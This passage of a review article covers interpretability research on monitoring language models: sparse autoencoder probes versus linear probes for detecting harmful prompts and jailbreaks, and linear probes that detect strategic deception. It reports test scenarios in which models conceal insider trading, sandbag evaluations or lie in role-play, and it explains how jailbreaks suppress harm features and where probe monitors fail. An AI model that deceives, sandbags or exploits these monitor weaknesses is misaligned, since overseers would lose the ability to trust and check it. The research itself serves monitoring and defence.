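In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al.), which reported a test that the team had expected SAEs to do well on. The team reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would have to rely on the important concepts, while a probe on the whole hidden state would have more room to pick up accidental patterns. The sparse probe should therefore perform better on unfamiliar data, even if it did no better on familiar data.

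The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model, from its hidden states at layer 20. A harmful prompt kept that label even if a jailbreak made the model comply. To test detection on unfamiliar data, the team changed both the source of the prompts and the jailbreaks applied to them.

| | Training and validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only look toxic, an internal chat dataset |
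| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role-play, a "cocky genius" persona, a computer-optimised suffix | "Evil confidant", a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words in this text; ignore this item in a list | Repeat this text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The harmless rewrites make the test hard because they keep the full text of a harmful request but ask for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. A probe that reacts to alarming words will flag them, and so will one that reacts to any unusual text around a request, since the rewrites and the jailbroken prompts both have such text.

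The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation data. Its AUROC was about 0.999 out of distribution, where it scored the harmless prompt above the harmful one in roughly one in a thousand pairs.

Single features did much worse and could not fit even the training data. The team then tried sparse probes with 2 to 50 features. In the summary, Smith and colleagues wrote that a probe needs about 20 features to fit the training set. In the detailed results, they wrote that 5 or more features largely close the gap to the linear probe, although a small gap generally remains. They did not reconcile the two figures. The sparse probes were near-perfect on familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

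The SAEs may have done worse because of their training data. The team had started with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, which had not been trained on the model's own side of chats. Fine-tuning them on chats closed about half of the gap, and the best single feature came close to the linear probe in some cases. Training new SAEs on chats from scratch worked no better. Resetting some of the features before fine-tuning or including the probe's own prompts didn't help noticeably either.

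### Where the information was lost

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden state and measured how much worse it did than a probe on the original.

| Loss from reading the reconstruction | Training | Test | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

This probe isn't sparse. If d_i is the direction of feature i, its score is

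w · h_hat = w · b_dec + (w · d_1) f_1 + (w · d_2) f_2 + …

so it uses every active feature, and its loss cannot come from choosing too few of them. The SAE must have left out something useful. On familiar prompts this hardly mattered, but on unfamiliar ones a loss of 0.048, if it is in AUROC, takes the probe from 0.999 to about 0.951. The share of wrongly ranked pairs then rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 49. Fine-tuning recovered only a fifth of this loss.

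Smith and colleagues considered four explanations for the weak transfer of the sparse probes and guessed that several applied. One was that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts the model uses. In that case even a perfect dictionary would not help, which they saw as a possible fundamental problem with SAEs. Another was that the concept is fuzzy and depends on the labelers' values, but then the linear probe's success would be surprising.

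Alternatively, the relevant concepts are simple, but the SAE has learned imprecise versions of them or lacks some of their directions. Better SAEs could fix both problems. The loss in the reconstruction is direct evidence that something is missing, but not that the missing part is a nameable concept.

The remaining explanation is that accidental patterns have features just as clean as those for harm, so making a probe sparse does not favor the harm features. The team had seen an example in an early version of the data, where one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was for question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions and the HarmBench prompts were all instructions. Another accidental clue was that some prompts ended in brackets.

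The team removed these clues before the final comparison. Both kinds of probe benefited, and without the cleaning the linear probe would presumably have learned the clues and transferred less well. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this made the test slightly unfair to SAEs. They also thought they could have found the clues without SAEs, given more time, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found such clues with simpler methods in a benchmark of many datasets. The SAEs' help in finding the clues is a good reason to use them when preparing data, but a weaker reason to use them as monitors, since the sparse probes had the same clean data and still did worse.

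The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. Google DeepMind found that max pooling did only slightly better than reading the features at the marker that ends the user's turn. The team suspected that the model gathers information about harm at that marker, which would leave little for max pooling to add from other tokens. In Anthropic's biology prompts, the evidence may have been more spread out.

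### Features that go quiet under a jailbreak

A later experiment suggests another reason why single features make poor alarms. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests with the same requests inside a jailbreak, such as instructions to play an amoral character. They looked only at the tokens of the request itself, which are the same in both versions, and ranked the features by how consistently their activity changed.

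In Llama-3.1-8B, all of the top 25 features were less active inside the jailbreak, and only six were active there at all on the training examples. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, labels the top feature as concerning the law on free speech and assembly. Its average activation fell from 11.9 to 2.7. Assogba and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request activates, rather than by adding new ones. A monitor that flags a request only when one of these features is active on its words would therefore miss most of the jailbroken versions.

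The meaning of these features is less clear. Their labels include music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. The nine features ranked just below the top one have almost the same average activation on plain requests, between 10.8 and 11.1. Features for nine unrelated concepts would be unlikely to have such similar averages, so they may all be responding to something the plain requests share, such as their position near the start of the text. The SAE also used the TopK rule, so some features may have dropped to zero only because others scored higher.

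The selected features do affect the model's behaviour, however. When Assogba and colleagues used them to push the hidden states back towards those of the plain request, Llama's safety score rose from 67.5 to 74.1 out of 100, with limited damage to its other abilities. A similar correction to the raw activations, under the same limit on damage, left the score at 67.4.

Information about harm may remain even when features are suppressed. Google DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful intent in jailbroken prompts almost perfectly, although in a different model. A sparse probe trained on jailbreaks can also use features that respond to the text of the jailbreak. New jailbreaks have different text, so such a probe could do poorly on the kind of transfer that Smith and colleagues tested.

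### The near-perfect probe on other data

Linear probes have reached an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, but Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the last layer of seven open models, each time with one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, but ranged from 0% to 43% on harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not used in training.

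These accuracies are measured at a fixed threshold, so a misplaced threshold can lower them even when a probe ranks prompts well, but it cannot fully explain the results. On Gemma 3 27B, one probe flagged none of the HarmBench prompts but 10.2% of the harmless prompts from another unfamiliar dataset. The flagged harmless prompts all scored above every HarmBench prompt, so the AUROC for this pair of datasets, which does not depend on the threshold, can be at most about 0.90.

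Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the prompts with innocent ones but keep the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the innocent versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so they had evidently been relying heavily on the phrasing of the harmful datasets. They also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming vocabulary. Three of the models were right at least 96% of the time when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, so the failure lay in what the probes had learned.

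The training data probably explain most of the difference from Google DeepMind's result. When the harmful examples come from one source and the harmless ones from another, a probe can separate them by any difference in style. Smith and colleagues had removed such differences where they found them, and their harmless rewrites meant the probe could not rely on vocabulary alone. Their unfamiliar test data may also have differed less from their training data, since HarmBench and AdvBench both consist largely of direct instructions. Wang and colleagues trained on datasets such as ForbiddenQuestions, which are full of questions, and tested on the instructions in HarmBench and AdvBench.

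With more varied training data, the results fall in between. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets, leaving out one at a time for testing. The raw probe's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on the datasets left out. An SAE probe reached 0.838 there, although it read a slightly earlier layer. Google DeepMind's 0.999 is therefore a poor estimate of how a linear probe will perform on real traffic, but the finding that linear probes transfer better than SAE probes has held up.

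### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

After the test, the Google DeepMind team deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs and turned to projects such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing results alone would not have been enough to justify this decision. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and for steering them, and most successes were in niche or contrived settings. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and suggested that linear probes were already good enough for many kinds of monitoring that take little compute.

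In the comments, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed with the team's interpretation of the test. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept, might not give sparse probes that transfer better. In Marks's view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe may use. Neel Nanda, one of the post's co-authors, replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that the gap they found meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

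Another commenter argued that the comparison was unfair because the features contain less information than the hidden state, and the probe gets labels for the exact concept that the benchmark measures. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's, so an SAE could represent the model's concept correctly and still lose points. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse. This objection has limited force for a runtime monitor meant to catch requests that the company considers harmful, but it matters more for one meant to predict what the model is about to do.

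The team's view had changed little by December 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the prediction about sparse probes as mostly false. It called SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommended building a dataset whenever researchers know what they want to study.

Marks had already raised a case where that may be impossible. A model might give the answer it takes to be correct, or the answer it expects a human to consider correct. Labelled examples can't distinguish these behaviours when both lead to the same answer, and the answers differ mainly when the human is wrong and so likely to mislabel the example. Reading the model's features might still show which it was doing. Someone questioned in a reply whether this would come up in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

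## Sparse features against simple baselines across many datasets

Google DeepMind's jailbreak test covered a single task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with probes on raw hidden states across 113 datasets and also found no overall advantage for the SAEs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

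### 113 datasets and four hard conditions

Each text in a dataset is labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one statement follows from another. A few datasets cover toxic or hateful text, but none has labels for whether the model itself is lying. The team read Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 hidden state at the last token of each text and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

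The team built each SAE probe by comparing every feature's average activation on the positive and negative training examples, keeping the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and fitting a logistic regression to them. It tried five methods on the raw hidden states: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed data, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

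Choosing among so many methods by test score will sometimes favor one that was just lucky. The team therefore chose as an engineer would have to, before seeing the test data. They trained every available method, picked the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and then measured it on the test set. They did this once with only the five baselines and once with the SAE probes added. They called this the "quiver of arrows" test, where each method is an arrow.

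Adding SAE probes to the methods an engineer can choose from can make the result worse. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. An engineer who picks the method with the higher validation score will choose the SAE probe and lose 0.02 on the test data. In the experiment with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

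Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this result, because an SAE discards information that a linear probe can use when it has plenty of data. They thought SAEs would help where a good probe is hard to learn, because relying on a short list of meaningful features would reduce overfitting. So they made the task harder in four ways.

| Condition | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
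| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted inputs | Translated, altered or harder test texts, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

The quiver test needs reliable validation data, so for label noise and shifted inputs the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other two conditions, the quiver test chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but they didn't raise the average. Some of those choices mean little, because with very few examples many methods had perfect validation scores and the team broke ties in favour of the SAE.

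Developers of deception monitors normally have scarce, imbalanced data, so these results count against using SAE probes for that purpose. But the imbalance tested was mild compared with what a monitor can face. Even when only 5% of examples were positive, they were 500 times as common as harmful conversations in a service where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful.

Newer kinds of SAE did not clearly help either. The team tested eight designs from 2023 and 2024 on a smaller Gemma model, and the slight improvement with newer designs was not statistically significant. SAEs that allowed more active features per token gave better probes, while the total number of features hardly mattered.

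### A feature that was active only in English

A good feature can fail when the data shifts. In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms or parlours had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but this dropped to 0.64 when the team translated the test texts into French. When the team had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one.

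The feature's label was accurate for every English example a reviewer would have seen. A monitor built on a feature for threats could have the same gap, and nobody would notice until someone made a threat in French.

Choosing features by their labels gave only small improvements. Kantamneni and colleagues asked o1, an OpenAI model, to rank the eight features in a probe by how relevant their labels seemed, then removed the least relevant ones. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three shifted datasets, much less than the shift had lowered it. On the living-room task, o1 ranked a feature labeled as laboratory equipment last, yet that feature did slightly better on the French texts than the living-room feature. They suspected either a poor label or an accidental clue in the test set.

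SAEs did better at exposing bad data. On a well-known grammar dataset, a majority of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. A single feature for ungrammatical text classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate over the whole test set. This could matter for deception, where labels are often doubtful. The noise experiment, which flipped labels at random, showed no such benefit, so any advantage may be limited to systematic labelling errors.

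Logistic regression could also find the mislabelled sentences once the team knew to look. In an Alignment Forum post, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that Neuronpedia's labels had made such problems considerably easier to spot. They also described a pattern in which an early result favoured SAEs, but the advantage disappeared once they put serious effort into the baseline.

### Probes that read every token

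Pooling was the clearest case of that pattern. The main experiments read only the last token, whereas Anthropic's biology classifier had done well using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled features this way on a sample of 60 datasets, the share of datasets where SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

But the baselines were still reading one token. Taking the maximum of each raw number in the hidden state, as Anthropic had done for its own baseline, worked poorly here. The team instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to read:

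a(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / (sum of exp(q · h) over all tokens)

score = a(1) (v · h(1)) + … + a(n) (v · h(n))

The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what counts as evidence in it. Once the engineer could also choose this attention probe, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. The three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so the sizes of these changes depend on a few datasets.

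An attention probe is also practical while a model is running. It needs only two dot products per token and two running totals, which takes far less compute than encoding every token with an SAE.

### The opposing result on safety data

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested three Gemma 2 models on detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. Their method sums each feature's activations over all tokens, then converts the total to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise. A logistic regression takes all of these binary values as input.

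The team scored the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On multilingual toxicity, classifiers using sparse features scored 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a linear probe on the hidden state. The sparse features still scored higher when the team cut the training data to a tenth of its original size.

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the outcome.

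| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 113, few of them about safety | Jailbreaks, harmful prompts, toxicity |
| Tokens read by the SAE probe | The last, or all in one test | All |
| Features used | 16 or 128 | All, as ones and zeros |
| Tokens read by the raw probe | The last, or all in one test | The last |
| Score | AUROC | F1 |

The most likely explanation is that the features are summed across tokens, while the baseline probe reads only the last one. A toxic word near the start of a message shows up in the summed features, but a last-token probe can use it only if the model has carried that information to the end. Kantamneni and colleagues made the same criticism. They had seen a similar advantage for their own SAE probes, and it shrank by half when they used an attention probe as the baseline.

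Converting the activations to ones and zeros could also have helped. Kantamneni and colleagues found that doing this after max pooling made their probes worse, but doing it after summing can give different values. A feature with an activation of 0.3 on each of five tokens has a sum of 1.5, which becomes 1, and a maximum of 0.3, which becomes 0. Their test therefore does not rule out that the version Gallifant and colleagues used was helpful. Comparing summed features with an attention probe on the same safety data would come closest to settling the matter, but neither group did this.

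The lead was also less stable than it appears from the headline figures. When Gallifant and colleagues trained on one language and tested on another, the full set of features had the highest peak scores but a lower average than a probe on a few selected features. Classifiers trained on English lost 15% to 20% of their F1 in other languages, which fits the living-room example.

In another experiment, Gallifant and colleagues used features from the prompt alone to predict whether the 9-billion-parameter chat model would answer a question correctly. Features from the 2-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as the larger model's own, with an F1 above 0.8 when the prompt included the right background passage. They took this as a hopeful sign that small models could oversee large ones. But the small model has no access to the large model's hidden states, so its features may instead measure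 how hard the question is, whereas a monitor for deception needs information about the particular model that might be lying.

### How a dictionary loses a signal

A linear probe can detect something that an SAE feature misses because the reconstruction may leave out part of the hidden state, as it did in Google DeepMind's test, or because the dictionary may have no feature for the concept, as with London boroughs that Claude could list. In both cases, the information may be unavailable to any monitor that reads the features, no matter how many it uses.

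When splitting or absorption lowers a feature's recall, the information is still present in other features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes an example of absorption in which a general "math" feature is inactive on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature is active instead. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption.

To see why, suppose a model represents "harmful request" with a direction p and adds a second direction c when the request is for ransomware. Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. An ordinary harmful request then gives the hidden state h = p, and a request for ransomware gives h = p + c.

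The obvious dictionary has one feature with direction p and one with direction c. On a ransomware request both are active, the reconstruction is exact and the penalty is 2λ. But training can find something cheaper. It can give the ransomware feature the direction p + c, which rebuilds the whole hidden state by itself, and change the encoder of the general feature to p − c. The general feature's score on a ransomware request is then

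(p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

The reconstruction is still exact, and the penalty has dropped to λ.

| Request | Feature "harmful request" | Feature "ransomware" | Linear probe along p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other harmful request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ransomware | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an engineer sets an alarm to go off when the "harmful request" feature exceeds 0.5. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 50 of them for ransomware, the alarm catches 950. Its recall is high, at 95%, but it misses every ransomware request. A reviewer who reads the feature's strongest examples will find only harmful requests and approve the label.

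The engineer can fix this by also monitoring the ransomware feature, but must first think to look for it among a million others. An SAE probe would pick it out automatically if the training data included requests for ransomware. Without such examples, nothing in training would lead the SAE probe to give that feature any weight, whereas a linear probe along p would still detect the requests. Absorption may therefore partly explain why SAE probes transfer worse to unfamiliar data, though the experiments above did not test this.

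### Measuring how often a feature misses

Templeton and colleagues could not rigorously measure how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. Tian and colleagues found a way to estimate part of this for thousands of features. They collect 15 texts that activate a feature and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method does not use the feature's label, so a bad label cannot affect the result.

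In a test on a dictionary of one million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well on new texts that closely resembled their own examples. But even among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on at most a fifth.

Low scores could mean that GPT had written poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed human judges 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real examples. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, close to the 83% for texts that had activated it.

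The 6% figure probably understates the problem for a monitor. The team excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 examples or that stopped responding when it shortened their texts. This removed up to 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries, which could easily include a feature for something as unusual as planning sabotage. The new texts also imitate the old ones. The living-room feature would probably score well because all of its imitations would be in English, and the absorbed "harmful request" feature probably would too, because none of its examples mention ransomware.

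Average sensitivity also fell across seven kinds of SAE as dictionaries grew. Rare concepts need large dictionaries, so an engineer who moves to a larger one to get a feature for sabotage may find that the feature is less reliable.

### A certificate for the whole dictionary

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, test the dictionary as a whole instead of one feature at a time. They replace the hidden state at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the rest of the model run as usual and measure how well it still predicts the next token. From this they derive a bound on the original model's average prediction loss:

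R(model) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη

R(proxy) is the loss of the model when it runs on reconstructions restricted to features from an earlier calibration sample. The term ε is the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, η is the share of new texts that need a feature outside the calibration sample, and Δ is the width of the range of possible losses. Further terms cover sampling error and shrink as the test set grows.

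Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the dictionary as informative enough to certify the model if the resulting bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all met this condition, but it is easy to meet. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token. With a proxy loss of 5 bits, ε of 0.5, Δ of 20 and η of 5%, the bound would be 6.5 bits, well below that.

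In Llama-3-8B, later layers were much easier to certify because the SAE reconstructed them better and the remaining layers amplified its errors less. In GPT-2 Small, there was little difference between layers. The layer with the best certificate may not be the best place for a monitor, since Kantamneni's and Gallifant's groups both got their best probes from middle layers.

A certificate of this kind could identify a dictionary too poor to use, but it cannot establish that the SAE preserves a safety signal. If the SAE drops a signal that matters at one token in 10,000, and the loss at that token rises by 5 bits, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also state that they do not assess what individual features mean.

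### Reading neurons without a dictionary

An SAE would be unnecessary if people could interpret the network's own neurons. A neuron in a language model is a unit inside an MLP that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds a fixed direction, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. The model already computes these activations, so a monitor could use them with little extra computation and no reconstruction error.

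Researchers turned to SAEs because most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

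On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V-shaped contour, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. The essay argues that most other neurons that seem to mix concepts grew from one central concept. For example, a language neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

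The essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

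Mowshowitz called the work a solid contribution but pointed out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. In a second audit, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. The same model scored 1.7% in 2023, so most of the increase must come from better tools and a different standard for what counts as readable.

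According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still seem mixed, and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The loose definition matters for a monitor because each related meaning that activates the neuron could cause a false alarm. For example, an alarm on the "iy" neuron would also go off at "do it yourself".

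Some concepts may also have no neuron of their own. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the same image model and found curve detectors that were not apparent from any single neuron. But Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which SAE features were worse than neurons at separating facts about geography.

Dean Ball wrote in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) that a full solution would, among other things, make possible a near-perfect "brain scan" that checks a deployed model for deception in real time. Ball added that Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about what follows. Cammarata calls deception a useful starting point but does not promise a deception neuron, and expects the parts that contribute to deception to have a finer structure. Cammarata also suggests that mapping the whole network may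 be easier than extracting one fuzzy concept from it.

Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could, combined with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. To find such a combination, an engineer would need either a nearly complete map of the network or labelled examples of the dangerous behaviour, and with enough labelled examples, they could train a linear probe straight away.

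## Strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B

Lies are usually harder to detect from text than harmful requests, because a lie can look exactly like an honest answer. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a linear probe that detects deception from the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers, at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained the probe on a few hundred simple facts, and it caught at least 95% of the deceptive responses in much more realistic settings. They also tried SAE features, which gave no improvement.

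### Training on contrasting instructions

Because labelled lies were scarce, the probe was trained on labelled instructions instead. Each training pair contains the same true statement twice. In one copy, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a dishonest person. The software inserts the statement as if the model had written it, so the answers are identical and the probe must use the hidden states to classify which instruction came before.

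The probe reads only the answer, because the instruction would reveal the label, and it skips the answer's last five tokens. With "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", it stops before "largest", when the model could still finish the sentence truthfully or falsely. The remaining difference between the two copies should represent what the model intends to do. The cut doesn't always hide whether the statement is true, though. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused the design on a smaller Llama model, and one of their shortened statements is "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", which already contains the true information that Pluto was reclassified.

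Each remaining token serves as a separate training example for a logistic regression. To score a new response, the probe rescales the numbers in each token's hidden state to a common range, scores every token and averages the scores, so one false sentence in a long report barely raises the result. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) retrained this probe for *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They chose the layer as Apollo did, by performance on a separate set of role-played lies, and arrived at layer 22 of 80.

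Apollo's team also trained a second probe on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

### Insider trading and deliberate underperformance

In the insider-trading test, the model acts as a trading bot at a company and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can admit or conceal the tip. In a follow-up version, a model that has already concealed the tip is asked to confirm its story. Another test covers sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, which a model might do to hide a dangerous ability from a safety evaluation. The prompt tells the model to do badly on some tasks and behave normally on others.

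The probe separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of chats unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. It might flag an honest trading bot more or less often, because the 1% applies only to the unrelated chats. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, if only one conversation in 10,000 were deceptive, more than 99% of the alarms would be false.

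Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called the results promising but insufficient as a robust defence against deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses. According to *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), Apollo's team also acknowledged that its probes can detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

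The test sets are also cleaner than real traffic, where a monitor would have to score ambiguous responses too. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used four of Apollo's datasets, in which GPT-4o had graded each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive. It removed the ambiguous ones, including 218 of the 473 insider-trading reports.

### The comparison with SAE features

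Apollo's team compared logistic regression on raw hidden states with a probe on SAE features and a simpler probe based on the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. According to Bajwa and Poesio's summary, logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated chats, while the methods were about equally good at separating deceptive from honest responses. An SAE monitor would therefore probably rank a lying trader above an honest one about as reliably as logistic regression, but raise more false alarms on ordinary conversations. That is a serious disadvantage for a runtime monitor, because nearly all of its traffic is ordinary.

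In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai trained the same kinds of probe on raw hidden states and on SAE features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B. The training examples included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The tests came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models tell for different reasons, such as keeping a user's gender secret or denying knowledge that could help someone do harm. For each test set, they also trained a new probe on one half and tested it on the other. This probe read the hidden state after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

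| Test set (AUROC) | Transferred probe, raw | Transferred probe, SAE | Probe trained on the test set, raw | Probe trained on the test set, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Keeping a user's gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to harmful quiz questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

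Three of the four transferred probes were at or below chance with both SAE features and raw hidden states, so the small gaps between them mean little. Probes trained on the test sets did almost equally well with either input, so the SAE had kept most of the usable information. The transferred probes failed mainly because what they had learned didn't carry over from one kind of lie to another, and using SAE features did not fix that.

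### What counts as deception

Chughtai later co-wrote a critique of tests like Apollo's, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). It defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A poker player's bluff fits this definition because the player makes it for its effect on an opponent. The definition excludes honest mistakes and reflexes, such as an opossum instinctively playing dead to mislead a predator. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum's reflex than to a bluff.

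To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the model still lies when the lie would no longer work. Most labels come from a grader who reads a single transcript and can't run that test.

Role-play makes the labels even less certain. The insider-trading prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a bot called Alpha, so the model may be writing a character who lies, without trying to fool anyone. Smith and colleagues saw signs of this in MASK, another honesty test. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent and denied a security breach when the President asked about it, but it also described its own "ramrod straight" posture, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, and most judged the MASK prompts much less plausible than real ones.

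A prompt can also change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it usually kept to that identity even when they tried to make it drop the role. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" is not a lie.

One way to avoid these problems is to label lies instead of intentions. Von Klinski and colleagues first check what a model answers as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, then count any contradiction of that answer as a lie, even in role-play. This label is much easier to verify, but it includes cases where a model plays a medieval physician at a user's request and excludes cases where a model misleads the user with carefully chosen true statements.

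### Topic, obedience or intent

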